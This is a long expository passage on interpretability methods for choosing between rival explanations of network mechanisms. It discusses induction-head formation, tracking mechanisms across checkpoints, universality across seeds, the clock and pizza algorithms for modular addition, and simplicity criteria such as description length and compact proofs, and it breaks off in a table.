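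Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as a language model's ability to predict tokens late in a text better than early ones. They measured it as the difference in loss (prediction error) between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed level. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss curve had a small bump. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed none of these changes.

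The models' mistakes also changed as the hypothesis predicts. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, they got better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at completing the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs".

The timing alone supports only a limited conclusion. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models might learn something more general at that point, such as how to combine the work of several layers, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for large models, so it is less surprising that two changes seem to coincide.

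They therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. In the altered models, the key at position $j$, which helps to set how strongly later positions attend to it, is a blend of two ordinary keys:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1 - s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets a number $s$ between 0 and 1 for each head. Because a key can now carry information about the previous token, a single layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

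This result counts against the idea that the models only had to learn to combine layers, since a one-layer model has only one layer of heads. But blended keys would help any mechanism that uses pairs of neighbouring tokens, so the experiment does not single out induction heads. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and rate this experiment as weak evidence about large models. Their strongest evidence came from ablating heads in small models. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to depend on induction heads. They did not ablate heads in their full-scale models.

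### Tracking a mechanism across checkpoints

A progress measure is a number, computed from a network's internals, that changes gradually as a mechanism forms. Researchers can use it to detect the mechanism before the network's behaviour changes. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues used such measures to study small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. According to Barez and colleagues, the networks soon learned their training examples, but their accuracy on new ones stayed near chance for a long time before rising sharply.

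Nanda and colleagues first found that the finished networks add by using trigonometric identities. They then derived measures of that mechanism and applied them to earlier checkpoints. The mechanism had been growing steadily while accuracy on new examples was still flat. Accuracy rose sharply as the network switched to the completed mechanism, and training then removed the parts that had memorised examples.

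The steady growth gives the account some support that the final network alone could not. However, the measures came from one explanation, and a researcher with a rival explanation would derive different ones. (The next section covers rival accounts of modular addition.) If both sets of measures rise together, the training history doesn't help us choose between the explanations. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all studies of this kind start from a finished mechanism and trace it back through training. This limitation matters less to someone who only wants to explain the finished network.

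Predicting a training result that nobody has seen is a harder test. Varma and colleagues explained the delayed improvement as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a generalising one, which differ in efficiency when training penalises large weights. Barez and colleagues report that this account correctly predicted two new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise returns to memorising. This supports the competition account but doesn't show which formula the generalising mechanism uses.

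Different measures can give different dates for the same mechanism. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work on a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters. Its induction heads developed mostly between about 9,000 and 17,500 steps of training, according to the usual score for induction behaviour. But the connection between those heads and the earlier-layer heads they rely on had been strengthening since about step 2,000. If a researcher dates one candidate mechanism with a behavioural score and its rival with a weight-based score, the order she finds may reflect the scores rather than the mechanisms.

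Wang, Baker and colleagues track the same model with a quantity called susceptibility, which doesn't require a finished explanation. They consider random variations of the weights around their trained values, with variations that raise the overall loss being less likely. For a head $C$ and a token $y$ that follows a context $x$, the susceptibility is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\,\Delta L_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\,\big]$$

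Here $\Delta L_C$ is the change in overall loss when only that head's weights vary, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the token, and $L$ is the overall loss. A negative value means changes to the head that harm the model overall also tend to make this token less likely, which suggests the head normally helps predict it. A positive value suggests the head normally makes the token less likely.

The model has 16 heads, so each token in its context gets 16 numbers. Wang, Baker and colleagues projected these onto a flat map at four checkpoints. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, tokens that continue a repeated sequence separated from the rest, as one would expect if the induction heads were forming. The maps also contained a group that nobody had been looking for, of spaces that follow other spaces, arranged roughly by how many spaces came before. The researchers suspect that the model counts spaces, but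 cannot fully explain how.

A researcher can therefore use susceptibilities to notice a mechanism missing from her candidate set. They are less useful for choosing between two algorithms that would use the same heads in the same way. The projection can also distort distances, and nobody yet knows whether the method would reveal much about larger models.

### Changing what the network learns

If two things appear together during training, a researcher can test whether they are connected by changing when one appears and checking whether the timing of the other changes too. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to language models that learn to fill in missing words. Some attention heads in these models come to follow the grammatical relations between words. Chen and colleagues report that this syntactic attention emerged during a sharp drop in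 the loss, before the models improved on a test of grammar, and that suppressing it during training delayed the improvement.

The delay makes coincidence an unlikely explanation. It does not show how the heads contribute to grammar, and the suppression may have interfered with other things they would have learned. Two candidate explanations that rely on syntactic attention would predict the same delay.

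A researcher can also change the training data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimate how much a training text $z$ contributes to the function of a particular head:

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

The first gradient describes how the loss on the text changes with the head's weights, and the second describes how a score $f$ for the head's function changes with those weights. The matrix $H$ accounts for the curvature of the loss. A text has a high value if learning to predict it also improves the head's score.

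Researchers retrained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, through the period when induction heads form. Leaving out the highest-scoring texts, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later or more weakly, and repeating those texts made them form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random texts had little effect. Many of the highest-scoring texts were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless characters.

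In-context learning weakened and strengthened along with the induction heads. This is causal evidence for the hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues, but it is less direct than Chen, Luo and Pan claim, because repetitive text might also teach a model other ways to exploit repetition. Removing that text would then reduce in-context learning even if induction heads contributed little. Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge that such hidden common causes may exist.

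The induction heads reached similar final scores whether the researchers removed or repeated the texts, so the texts affect how quickly induction heads form more than whether they form. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the training samples in one part of this period.

This method could help a researcher choose between two explanations that assign different functions to the same head. The researcher would define a score for each function, find the texts that promote it, and retrain without them. The method would be much less useful for deciding which of several similar heads belongs in a circuit, because texts that promoted one induction head promoted the others too. Retraining also takes a lot of compute. For models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, Chen, Luo and Pan examined the high-scoring texts but did not retrain.

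### When heads change roles

A mechanism can persist while the heads that implement it change. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced circuits in Pythia models across 154 checkpoints and 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started to act as a name mover for IOI after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which promoted the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost this function late in training, just as a different head took it on. The model's performance on the tasks remained stable.

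To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the model performs IOI at the end of training. They found much the same three steps as in GPT-2: detecting the repeated name, inhibition, and favouring the other name. For each step, they then computed

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads assigned to the step}}{\text{effect of ablating all components that could do the step}}$$

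The heads were chosen again at each checkpoint according to what they did at that point. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. No share changed dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

This is good evidence that the same broad algorithm persisted, but it doesn't rule out others. With a share of 50%, other components account for half of the effect. Tigges and colleagues also derived their measures from the final algorithm, so the measures might have missed an earlier one that used the same types of heads in a different way. They caution that they studied only one family of models, on tasks that small models can do, and that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

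An explanation that names a particular head may be true for only part of training. One Pythia head copied the remaining name at 20 billion tokens but no longer did at 40 billion, even though the more general explanation, that name-mover heads copy the remaining name, can hold for most of training. A researcher should therefore not reject an explanation because its heads did something else earlier, or expect it to hold unchanged after further training.

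*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that a science of AI must study how training produces behaviour. It also argues that if the neurons involved in a task keep changing during training, an account that names a particular neuron is at the wrong level of description. That is reasonable for a theory of how models learn a task, but an engineer who wants to edit one finished model still needs to know which attention heads perform the task in that model.

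### Remnants of training and parts that only help with learning

The position paper also describes a case in which training history changed how researchers understood a finished network. Some neurons in classifiers are class-selective, meaning that they respond to only one of the classes the network can choose between. Leavitt and Morcos reported in 2021 that these neurons harm performance, and Ranadive and colleagues showed in 2023 that they are a remnant of early training. Class-selective neurons had earlier seemed a promising way to explain classifiers, since a neuron active only for crocodiles could easily be taken for the network's crocodile detector.

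The neurons are selective, so a researcher who checked only what they respond to would have found nothing wrong with the explanation. Evidence on performance had already cast doubt on it before anyone traced the neurons' history. The history then explained why a trained network would contain such conspicuous neurons if they don't help it classify.

Conversely, a part can matter for learning but much less for the final computation. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt in which some induction heads turned into function vector heads during training. Function vector heads represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, and models come to rely mainly on them to pick up a task from a few examples. If a researcher prevented induction heads from forming and this ability suffered, she might wrongly conclude that the finished model relies mainly on induction heads.

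Blocking a part during training also produces a different network. Suppose the original XOR network uses the OR formula, and a researcher retrains it so that no neuron can represent "a or b". The new network might learn the difference formula and solve the task equally well, but she couldn't conclude from this that the original never needed "a or b". Retraining can help her learn which solutions are possible, but she has to intervene on the original network to find out which one it uses.

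### When the checkpoints are missing

Researchers often can't study a network's training history because nobody published it. Outside researchers generally don't have the checkpoints or training data of commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude. They could train a similar model and save its checkpoints, but, like the readable networks in the previous section, that model may learn a different mechanism.

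Public checkpoints may be too far apart to show which of two mechanisms appeared first. After the first 1,000 steps, Pythia's are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Only one of them, at about 4.2 billion tokens, falls within the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in their own models. That is enough to show that something changed, but not in what order. Because Pythia's data and training settings are public, Chen, Luo and Pan could rerun that part of training and examine it more closely.

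## Comparing independently trained networks

A researcher can also check whether her explanation fits other networks trained on the same task. She can retrain the network with a different seed or use one that someone else trained.

Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that separately trained networks tend to learn the same features and circuits. This is the universality hypothesis, and induction heads, which turn up in many language models, are a standard example. The hypothesis suggests a way to choose between explanations, since a mechanism found in many separately trained networks is less likely to be an artefact of one analysis. To use it, a researcher would:

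1. State each candidate at the level of detail on which the candidates differ.
2. Collect networks that differ from the original in seed, then others that differ in data or architecture.
3. Apply a test that either candidate could fail, and try it first on a network with a planted mechanism.
4. Record the share of networks in which each candidate passes.

### Four ways in which networks can agree

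Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, distinguish four senses of universality. Two XOR networks could agree in:

- function, if they give the same output for every input
- algorithm, if both use the OR formula
- representation, if the activations of both carry the value of "a or b", perhaps spread over different neurons
- components, if each has a neuron that specialises in "a or b"

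Agreement in function can't break a tie, because every candidate already accounts for the network's outputs.

Gurnee and colleagues tested agreement in components under favourable conditions, using five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most with its own over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the highest correlation found after randomly mixing the other model's neurons within each layer. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5 across the other four models.

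Only 1.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 Medium (1,253 of 98,304) and 4.2% of those in GPT-2 Small passed. The universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation. One was active when the previous token contained a comma, and another in medical text.

The cut-off is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, and the count depends heavily on it. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the count for GPT-2 small three-quarters of the way through training, scoring each pair of models separately. They found that 11.3% of neurons were universal at a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. They also report that zeroing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others had little effect. If that is right, GPT-2 could lose about 95% of its MLP neurons almost without harm. This is surprising enough that someone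 should repeat the experiment before relying on it.

Two networks can spread the same feature over their neurons in different ways, so they could still share many algorithms even if they have few universal neurons. Researchers have mostly compared algorithms in much smaller networks.

### The clock and the pizza

The best-studied case is modular addition, the task on which Nanda and colleagues tracked a mechanism through training. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock 10 + 3 = 1. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms for this task. Both place each number on a circle, measuring angles anticlockwise from the right, with 30 degrees for each hour in the 12-hour example.

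The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found, adds the angles. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, which makes 390°, the same direction as 30°, where 1 is. A network has only the coordinates of the two points, (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1), so it has to multiply them:

$$\cos(300° + 90°) = 0.5 \times 0 - (-0.87) \times 1 = 0.87$$

This is the horizontal coordinate of 1, and a similar formula gives the vertical one. Attention can supply the multiplication.

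The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The average of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies in the direction of 15°, half of 30°. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its average on the same line through the centre:

| Sum | Average of the two points | Direction | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | (0.93, 0.25) | 15° | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | (0.68, 0.18) | 15° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | (0.25, 0.07) | 15° | 0.26 |
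| 6 + 7 | (−0.93, −0.25) | 195° | 0.97 |

The network therefore only has to determine which line the average is on, or which slice of the pizza it falls in. Because the line extends to both sides of the centre, this takes absolute values, which an MLP layer can compute easily.

The pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both pairs average to the centre of the circle. Networks get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair opposite each other on one circle is not opposite on another. In one network that added numbers modulo 59, a single circle gave the right answer 32.8% of the time, and three circles together gave it 91.4% of the time.

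If $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers, the two algorithms give a possible answer $c$ these scores:

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance from the centre in the table. Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart:

- Gradient symmetricity compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the vector for $a$ and in the vector for $b$. The pizza adds the vectors first, so the responses are the same and the measure is close to 1. In the clock, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other, so the responses generally differ.
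- Distance irrelevance takes the spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference $a - b$, and divides it by the spread over all pairs. It is low for the pizza, because the difference largely determines the score, and higher for the clock.

A transformer with its attention fixed at a constant scored 0.99 on gradient symmetricity and 0.17 on distance irrelevance, which indicates the pizza algorithm. A transformer with ordinary attention scored 0.33 and 0.85, which indicates the clock algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's output logits. The clock formula still explained 75%, so a researcher who knew only the clock algorithm might have accepted it as the explanation.

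Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with different mixtures of constant and learned attention. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks fell in between. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these could use some of their circles as clocks and others as pizzas, although they infer this from the gradual change in the measures. If they are right, a researcher who asks which of the two algorithms such a network runs is wrong to assume that it runs only one.

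### Whether the two algorithms are one

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways to carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13, because 7 × 13 = 91. For example, 10 is the only number in that range that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

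In a network that does modular addition, each neuron's response rises and falls as a wave with a certain frequency as the input number increases. If the network adds modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds equally to all numbers that have the same remainder after division by 6. For a prime such as 67, no frequency divides the numbers into such exact groups, but each neuron still responds most strongly to a set of numbers that are close together when all the numbers are placed around a circle according to its frequency. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. The network combines several frequencies, and the right answer is the one whose score all of them raise.

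They trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers under many settings. Before the nonlinear step, the activations of first-layer neurons closely followed a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, and replacing the neurons with fitted waves usually preserved the network's accuracy. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as they had predicted. When the modulus was 66, the networks also tended to use frequencies that divide it exactly.

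This is good evidence that the neurons compute waves, but weaker evidence about the abstract algorithm. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that any wave-shaped neuron meets their definition of responding to an approximate coset. Their prediction about the number of frequencies also starts from a sum of the clock's scores, so it would hold for a network that runs the clock. The preference for exact divisors is more specific to their account, but it can't be tested on a prime modulus such as the 59 that Zhong and colleagues used.

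*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same team, goes further and claims that the clock does not arise in practice. The team took two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one of each kind, and looked at all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, these neurons' activations formed the flat disc expected of a pizza, with two directions accounting for more than 99% of the variance.

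They also prove that the clock cannot occur in the first layer, but the proof assumes that every neuron there is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. In transformers with ordinary attention, they found that some neurons also contain a wave in $a + b$, which is what a clock would produce. Their comparison of many trained networks gives mixed results. They used a statistical distance that is 0 when two groups of networks have the same distribution. Between transformers with constant and ordinary attention, this distance was only 0.03 for the inputs to which neurons respond most strongly, but 0.78 for gradient symmetricity. Neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures always separates the two designs, but on average the designs clearly differ. The networks therefore seem to have more in common than the names "clock" and "pizza" suggest, though differences remain.

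Whether these transformers agree depends on what a researcher compares:

| Level of description | Constant and ordinary attention |
|---|---|
| Function | Same: both add modulo 59 |
| Overall strategy | Same: both combine several frequencies |
| Shape of first-layer activations for one frequency | Nearly the same disc |
| How the scores depend on the two inputs | Different on average, with some overlap |
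| Frequencies used | Vary between training runs |

Suppose the clock and the pizza are both in the candidate set for one network. The overall strategy recurs in every network, but it supports both candidates equally because both include it. Only agreement on how the scores depend on the inputs could favour one of them, and that is where the networks differ. (McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets also appear in networks that multiply elements of other groups, the subject of a later section.)

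### Features that match after a rotation

Two language models may represent the same features along different axes. Retraining a network, unlike retraining an SAE on it, changes the activations, so a direction that represents a feature in the first network may not represent anything in the second.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters that differ only in their seeds. An SAE trained on one model did worse on the middle and later layers of another than simply guessing the average activation. McCann then looked for the rotation $R$ that best lines up the two models:

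$$R = \arg\min_{O} \lVert A_2\, O - A_1 \rVert$$

Here $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two models' activations on the same text, and $O$ ranges over rotations (and reflections). After this alignment alone, the first model's SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the other models' activations. The rotations looked random, as if each model's axes were independent of the others'.

McCann predicts that once researchers correct for the rotation, tools that work on activations, such as SAEs and steering vectors, will transfer between models better than tools that work on weights, a group in which McCann includes ablating components. Results from a small transformer trained on bracket sequences fit this prediction. A rotation restored the SAE's performance there too, but even the best alignment of the weights left errors more than 260 times the limit McCann had set. The effects of ablating components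 in one network predicted those in another only moderately well, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.69. If McCann is right, a mismatch between two networks' weights is poor evidence that their features differ.

However, reconstruction is a lenient test. In the bracket transformer, the SAE explained 98% to 99% of the variance in another network's rotated activations, but it also explained 94% to 98% in random noise with the same average and correlations as real activations. Most of the recovery could therefore come from aligning the overall shape of the activations rather than individual features. Checking whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models is more informative. On Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, so it explains only part of the difference between the models. The steering experiments used unrotated vectors, which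 transferred badly, so they don't test whether rotating the vectors would fix the problem.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Before any correction, over 99% of SAE features in the middle layers had a decoder match above 0.5 in another model, and the average best match was above 0.9. With random axes, the best match among about 4,000 directions in 512 dimensions would typically be around 0.16. The high matches could have arisen if the SAEs started from the same seed, as happened with Gemma Scope, and kept many of their initial directions. Until someone explains the discrepancy, this single-author preprint is better treated as a reason to allow for rotation than as proof that features are universal.

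The universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found are compatible with the residual stream being rotated from one network to another. The residual stream has no built-in axes, but each MLP neuron applies its nonlinear function to its own value, so training can't rotate the neurons freely.

### When recurrence misleads

As with repeated searches of one network, an explanation can recur because the researcher used the same method each time. Suppose she accepts the clock for any network in which its formula explains at least 70% of the variance. She would accept it for the pizza network too, and could find it in a hundred more networks without learning which algorithm they run. To guard against this kind of error, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also tested an MLP that receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together. They found a clearly different shape in its first layer,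 so their method does not find a disc everywhere.

Networks can also agree because they trained on the same data. If most of the medical text in a dataset consists of journal abstracts, a neuron that responds to medical words in one model will correlate with a neuron that responds to academic style in another. The researcher could tell the two neurons apart by testing them on medical text from a patient forum. If both models did learn the same feature because they trained on the same data, the feature is real, but she has no reason to expect it in a model trained on different data. Gurnee and colleagues kept the data and architecture fixed, so their study can't show how much of the agreement would remain if either changed.

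A network may also have an unusual mechanism. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to perfect accuracy, but only 34% of the one-layer models and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers placed the numbers on circles clean enough to meet their strict criterion. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which they left for later work. Rejecting an account of such a network because it fits neither the clock nor the pizza would mean judging it by a selected minority of networks.

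A mechanism's rarity is still a reason to ask for better evidence that a network uses it. Suppose 95 of 100 networks trained in the same way use mechanism A and 5 use mechanism B. Before examining another such network, a researcher should consider A 19 times as likely as B. If she then runs an intervention whose result is 50 times as likely under B, the odds become 50 to 19 in favour of B, a probability of about 72%. One good experiment on the network itself can therefore outweigh B's rarity in the others. The starting odds apply only to networks trained under the same conditions, since a change in width or attention was enough to switch networks from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm.

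## Preferring the simplest explanation

When several explanations remain, researchers often keep the simplest, but they measure simplicity in different ways. Some count the components in a circuit, some count the bits needed to describe an explanation, and others look at how short a proof about the network can be when it uses the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi caution that different measures can rank the same explanations differently.

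### The number of components

Wang and colleagues, who found the IOI circuit in GPT-2 by hand, wanted every head in it to be necessary. The obvious test is to remove a head and see whether performance drops. But if two heads do the same job, removing either one changes nothing. Their minimality criterion therefore lets the researcher remove other heads first. A head $v$ in a circuit $C$ passes if this difference is large for some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit:

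$$\big|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\big|$$

For IOI, $F$ is the average margin between the right and wrong names. A second criterion, completeness, requires the circuit and the full model to still have similar margins after any set $K$ is removed from both.

Suppose a model has only two heads, $v$ and $w$. The margin is 3 with either head alone or both together, and 0 with neither.

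| Circuit | Margin | Does every head pass minimality? | Is the circuit complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 3 | yes | no |
| $w$ | 3 | yes | no |
| $v$ and $w$ | 3 | yes | yes |

All three circuits pass the minimality test, so a "minimal" circuit need not be the smallest. The one-head circuits are smaller, but each leaves out a head that could produce the behaviour by itself. Choosing by size would give a tie between two incomplete explanations. Checking completeness also takes a lot of computation. The IOI circuit has 26 heads, so there are $2^{26}$, or about 67 million, sets to remove, and each extra head doubles the number.

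Finding the smallest circuit is harder still. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so the number of ways to choose some of them has 9,781 digits, far too many to check one by one. Adolfi and colleagues showed in 2024 that finding the smallest circuit is intractable in general, so researchers can't expect a shortcut that works on every network. Automated methods return circuits that are only approximately the smallest. In a large model, "the smallest circuit" therefore means the smallest that anyone has found, and a different search might find a smaller one.

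The number of components also doesn't reflect their size. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 24 times as many weights as an attention head, but each counts as one component.

Méloux and colleagues worked with networks small enough to avoid the search problem, and still concluded that sparsity could not single out one explanation. They ask whether anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. They don't test this separately, but one of their examples supports their conclusion. In an XOR network with 59 perfect circuits, they list 24 valid readings of a single circuit. In twelve, one first-layer neuron computes "not both" and its neighbour computes "neither", and in the other twelve the roles are swapped. All 24 use the same neurons and connections, so circuit size can't rank them.

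The length of the formula can rank some of them, but it may do so too early. Let $P$ stand for "not both" and $Q$ for "neither". Two of the readings agree about every hidden neuron. In both, one second-layer neuron computes "$P$ implies $Q$", which is false only when $P$ is true and $Q$ is false, and the other computes "$P$ or $Q$". The readings differ only in the last step:

- In the shorter reading, the output is the opposite of "$P$ implies $Q$", and the other neuron plays no part.
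- In the longer reading, the output is 1 when "$P$ or $Q$" is true and "$P$ implies $Q$" is false.

Both formulas give XOR on all four inputs. To test them, a researcher could copy the activation of the "$P$ or $Q$" neuron from a run on (1, 1), where its value is 0, into a run on (0, 1). The shorter formula predicts that the output will stay at 1, and the longer one predicts that it will fall to 0. Since this experiment could distinguish the two, the researcher has no need to choose the shorter formula just because it is shorter.

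### The number of bits

Description length is the number of bits needed to state something in a chosen code. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply it to SAEs by imagining that one person has to send a network's activations to another. For each token, the sender names the active features and gives the strength of each. Naming one feature in a dictionary of $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and giving its strength takes $B$ bits at the chosen precision. Features that the sender doesn't mention count as 0, so they cost nothing. If $L$ features are active, then

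$$\text{bits per token} \lesssim L\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

This is only an upper bound because a better code could, for example, give common features shorter names.

For one public SAE on GPT-2, $L$ is 65, $D$ is 25,000 and $B$ is 7, which gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. The table compares this with sending the raw activations and with an extreme dictionary that has one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens.

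| What the sender uses | Active features | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | 5,376 |
| SAE with 25,000 features | 65 | 1,405 |
| One feature for every possible text | 1 | about 2,006 |

Sending the raw activations doesn't require identifying which features are active, so it takes 768 × 7 bits per token. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison slightly favors the SAE, because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance. The receiver also needs the dictionary, which takes about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number. The savings per token would offset this after about 39,000 tokens.

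The last row shows the problem with minimizing only the number of active features. That dictionary is as sparse as possible, but it is a lookup table too large to store. Even without counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary, it uses more bits per token than the SAE.

Ayonrinde and colleagues looked for the shortest description of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by training SAEs of different widths and sparsities to the same reconstruction error. When many features were active, they were small fragments of digits. When very few were active, they resembled whole digits from the dataset. Description length was lowest in between, where the features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. The result is appealing, but MNIST images are much simpler than a language model's activations, and the researchers did not look for a minimum on GPT-2.

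Description length can also help with feature splitting, in which a wider SAE divides one feature into several narrower ones. Suppose 10% of texts are in French and 10% are legal documents. An SAE could learn one feature for each property, or three features that are never active together: French only, legal only, and both. If the sender codes each feature separately, a feature that is active with probability $p$ costs on average

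$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per text to say whether it is active.

| Share of texts that are both French and legal | Features | Average number active | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | two | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% | three | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 9% | two | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 9% | three | 0.11 | 0.60 |

Three features always score better than two on sparsity, but on description length, two score better when the properties are nearly unrelated and three score better when they usually occur together.

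This is a sensible rule for compressing data, but what it selects depends on how often the properties coincide in the researcher's texts. If she added more French contracts, the shortest dictionary could change while the network stayed the same. Perhaps training on such texts would also lead the network to store "French and legal" as a separate feature, but that is a different claim, which she could test by intervening on the network.

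Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say this approach makes feature-based explanations unique. It can help a researcher choose an SAE's width and sparsity, but it offers little help in choosing between SAEs trained from different random seeds. Two SAEs with the same width, precision and number of active features have the same length by the formula above, even if they share only a third of their features.

### How the choice of language changes the ranking

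Which of two explanations is shorter can depend on the language used to write them. With AND, OR and NOT gates, the OR formula for XOR, "(a or b) and not (a and b)", takes four gates, and the difference formula, "(a and not b) or (b and not a)", takes five. The order reverses if the only gates are OR and AND-NOT, which returns 1 only when its first input is 1 and its second is 0. The difference formula then takes three gates. The OR formula still takes four, because "a and b" has to be written as "a and not (a and not b)", which uses two.

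| Gates that count as one step | OR formula | Difference formula |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT | 4 | 5 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 4 | 3 |
| Any gate that a single neuron can compute | 3 | 3 |

The last row uses operations natural for a network. A neuron that adds its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold can compute "not both" or "a but not b" as easily as "a or b". The two formulas are equally simple in this language, which is perhaps the least arbitrary of the three.

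A theorem about Kolmogorov complexity seems to offer a way out. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The invariance theorem states that for any two general-purpose programming languages $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \leq c \quad \text{for every } x$$

To prove this, we can turn a program in $V$ into a program in $U$ by putting an interpreter for $V$, written in $U$, in front of it. This adds the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every $x$. The same method works in the other direction, and $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter.

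An explanation that is more than $2c$ bits shorter than another in $U$ is therefore also shorter in $V$, because translation can lengthen the first by at most $c$ bits and shorten the second by at most $c$. But rival explanations of one behaviour are often close in length. If the interpreters take 1,000 bits, the theorem guarantees the same ranking only for differences above 2,000 bits, and an extra gate adds only a few. No procedure finds the shortest program for every object, so in practice researchers compare the output of some compression method, and the result can depend on which method they choose.

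This is also why Bushnaq and colleagues have to use stand-ins for simplicity in parameter decomposition. Their method shortens the description of the weights that a network uses on each input, but they want a short description of the computation. The two can differ. In one toy network, 64 separate circuits fall into eight groups, and each group adds up to a single rank-one matrix. A decomposition into eight parts is shorter than one into 64, but each part combines eight mechanisms that are never active together. Their penalty on frequently used parts guards against this case, but they accept that their measure may fail in other ways they haven't noticed.

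### The length of a proof

Compact proofs, a method that Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024, give simplicity a more definite purpose. A researcher turns her explanation into a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. She then judges the explanation by how close this minimum is to the true accuracy and how much computation the proof takes.

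Suppose a network receives four numbers from 1 to 100 and should return the largest. By design, it gives each number a score that depends only on that number, and returns the number with the highest score. The researcher's explanation is that larger numbers get higher scores. The weights follow this rule, except that 58 scores slightly higher than 59.

| Proof | Work | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
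| Run the network on every input | 100 million runs | 99.96% |
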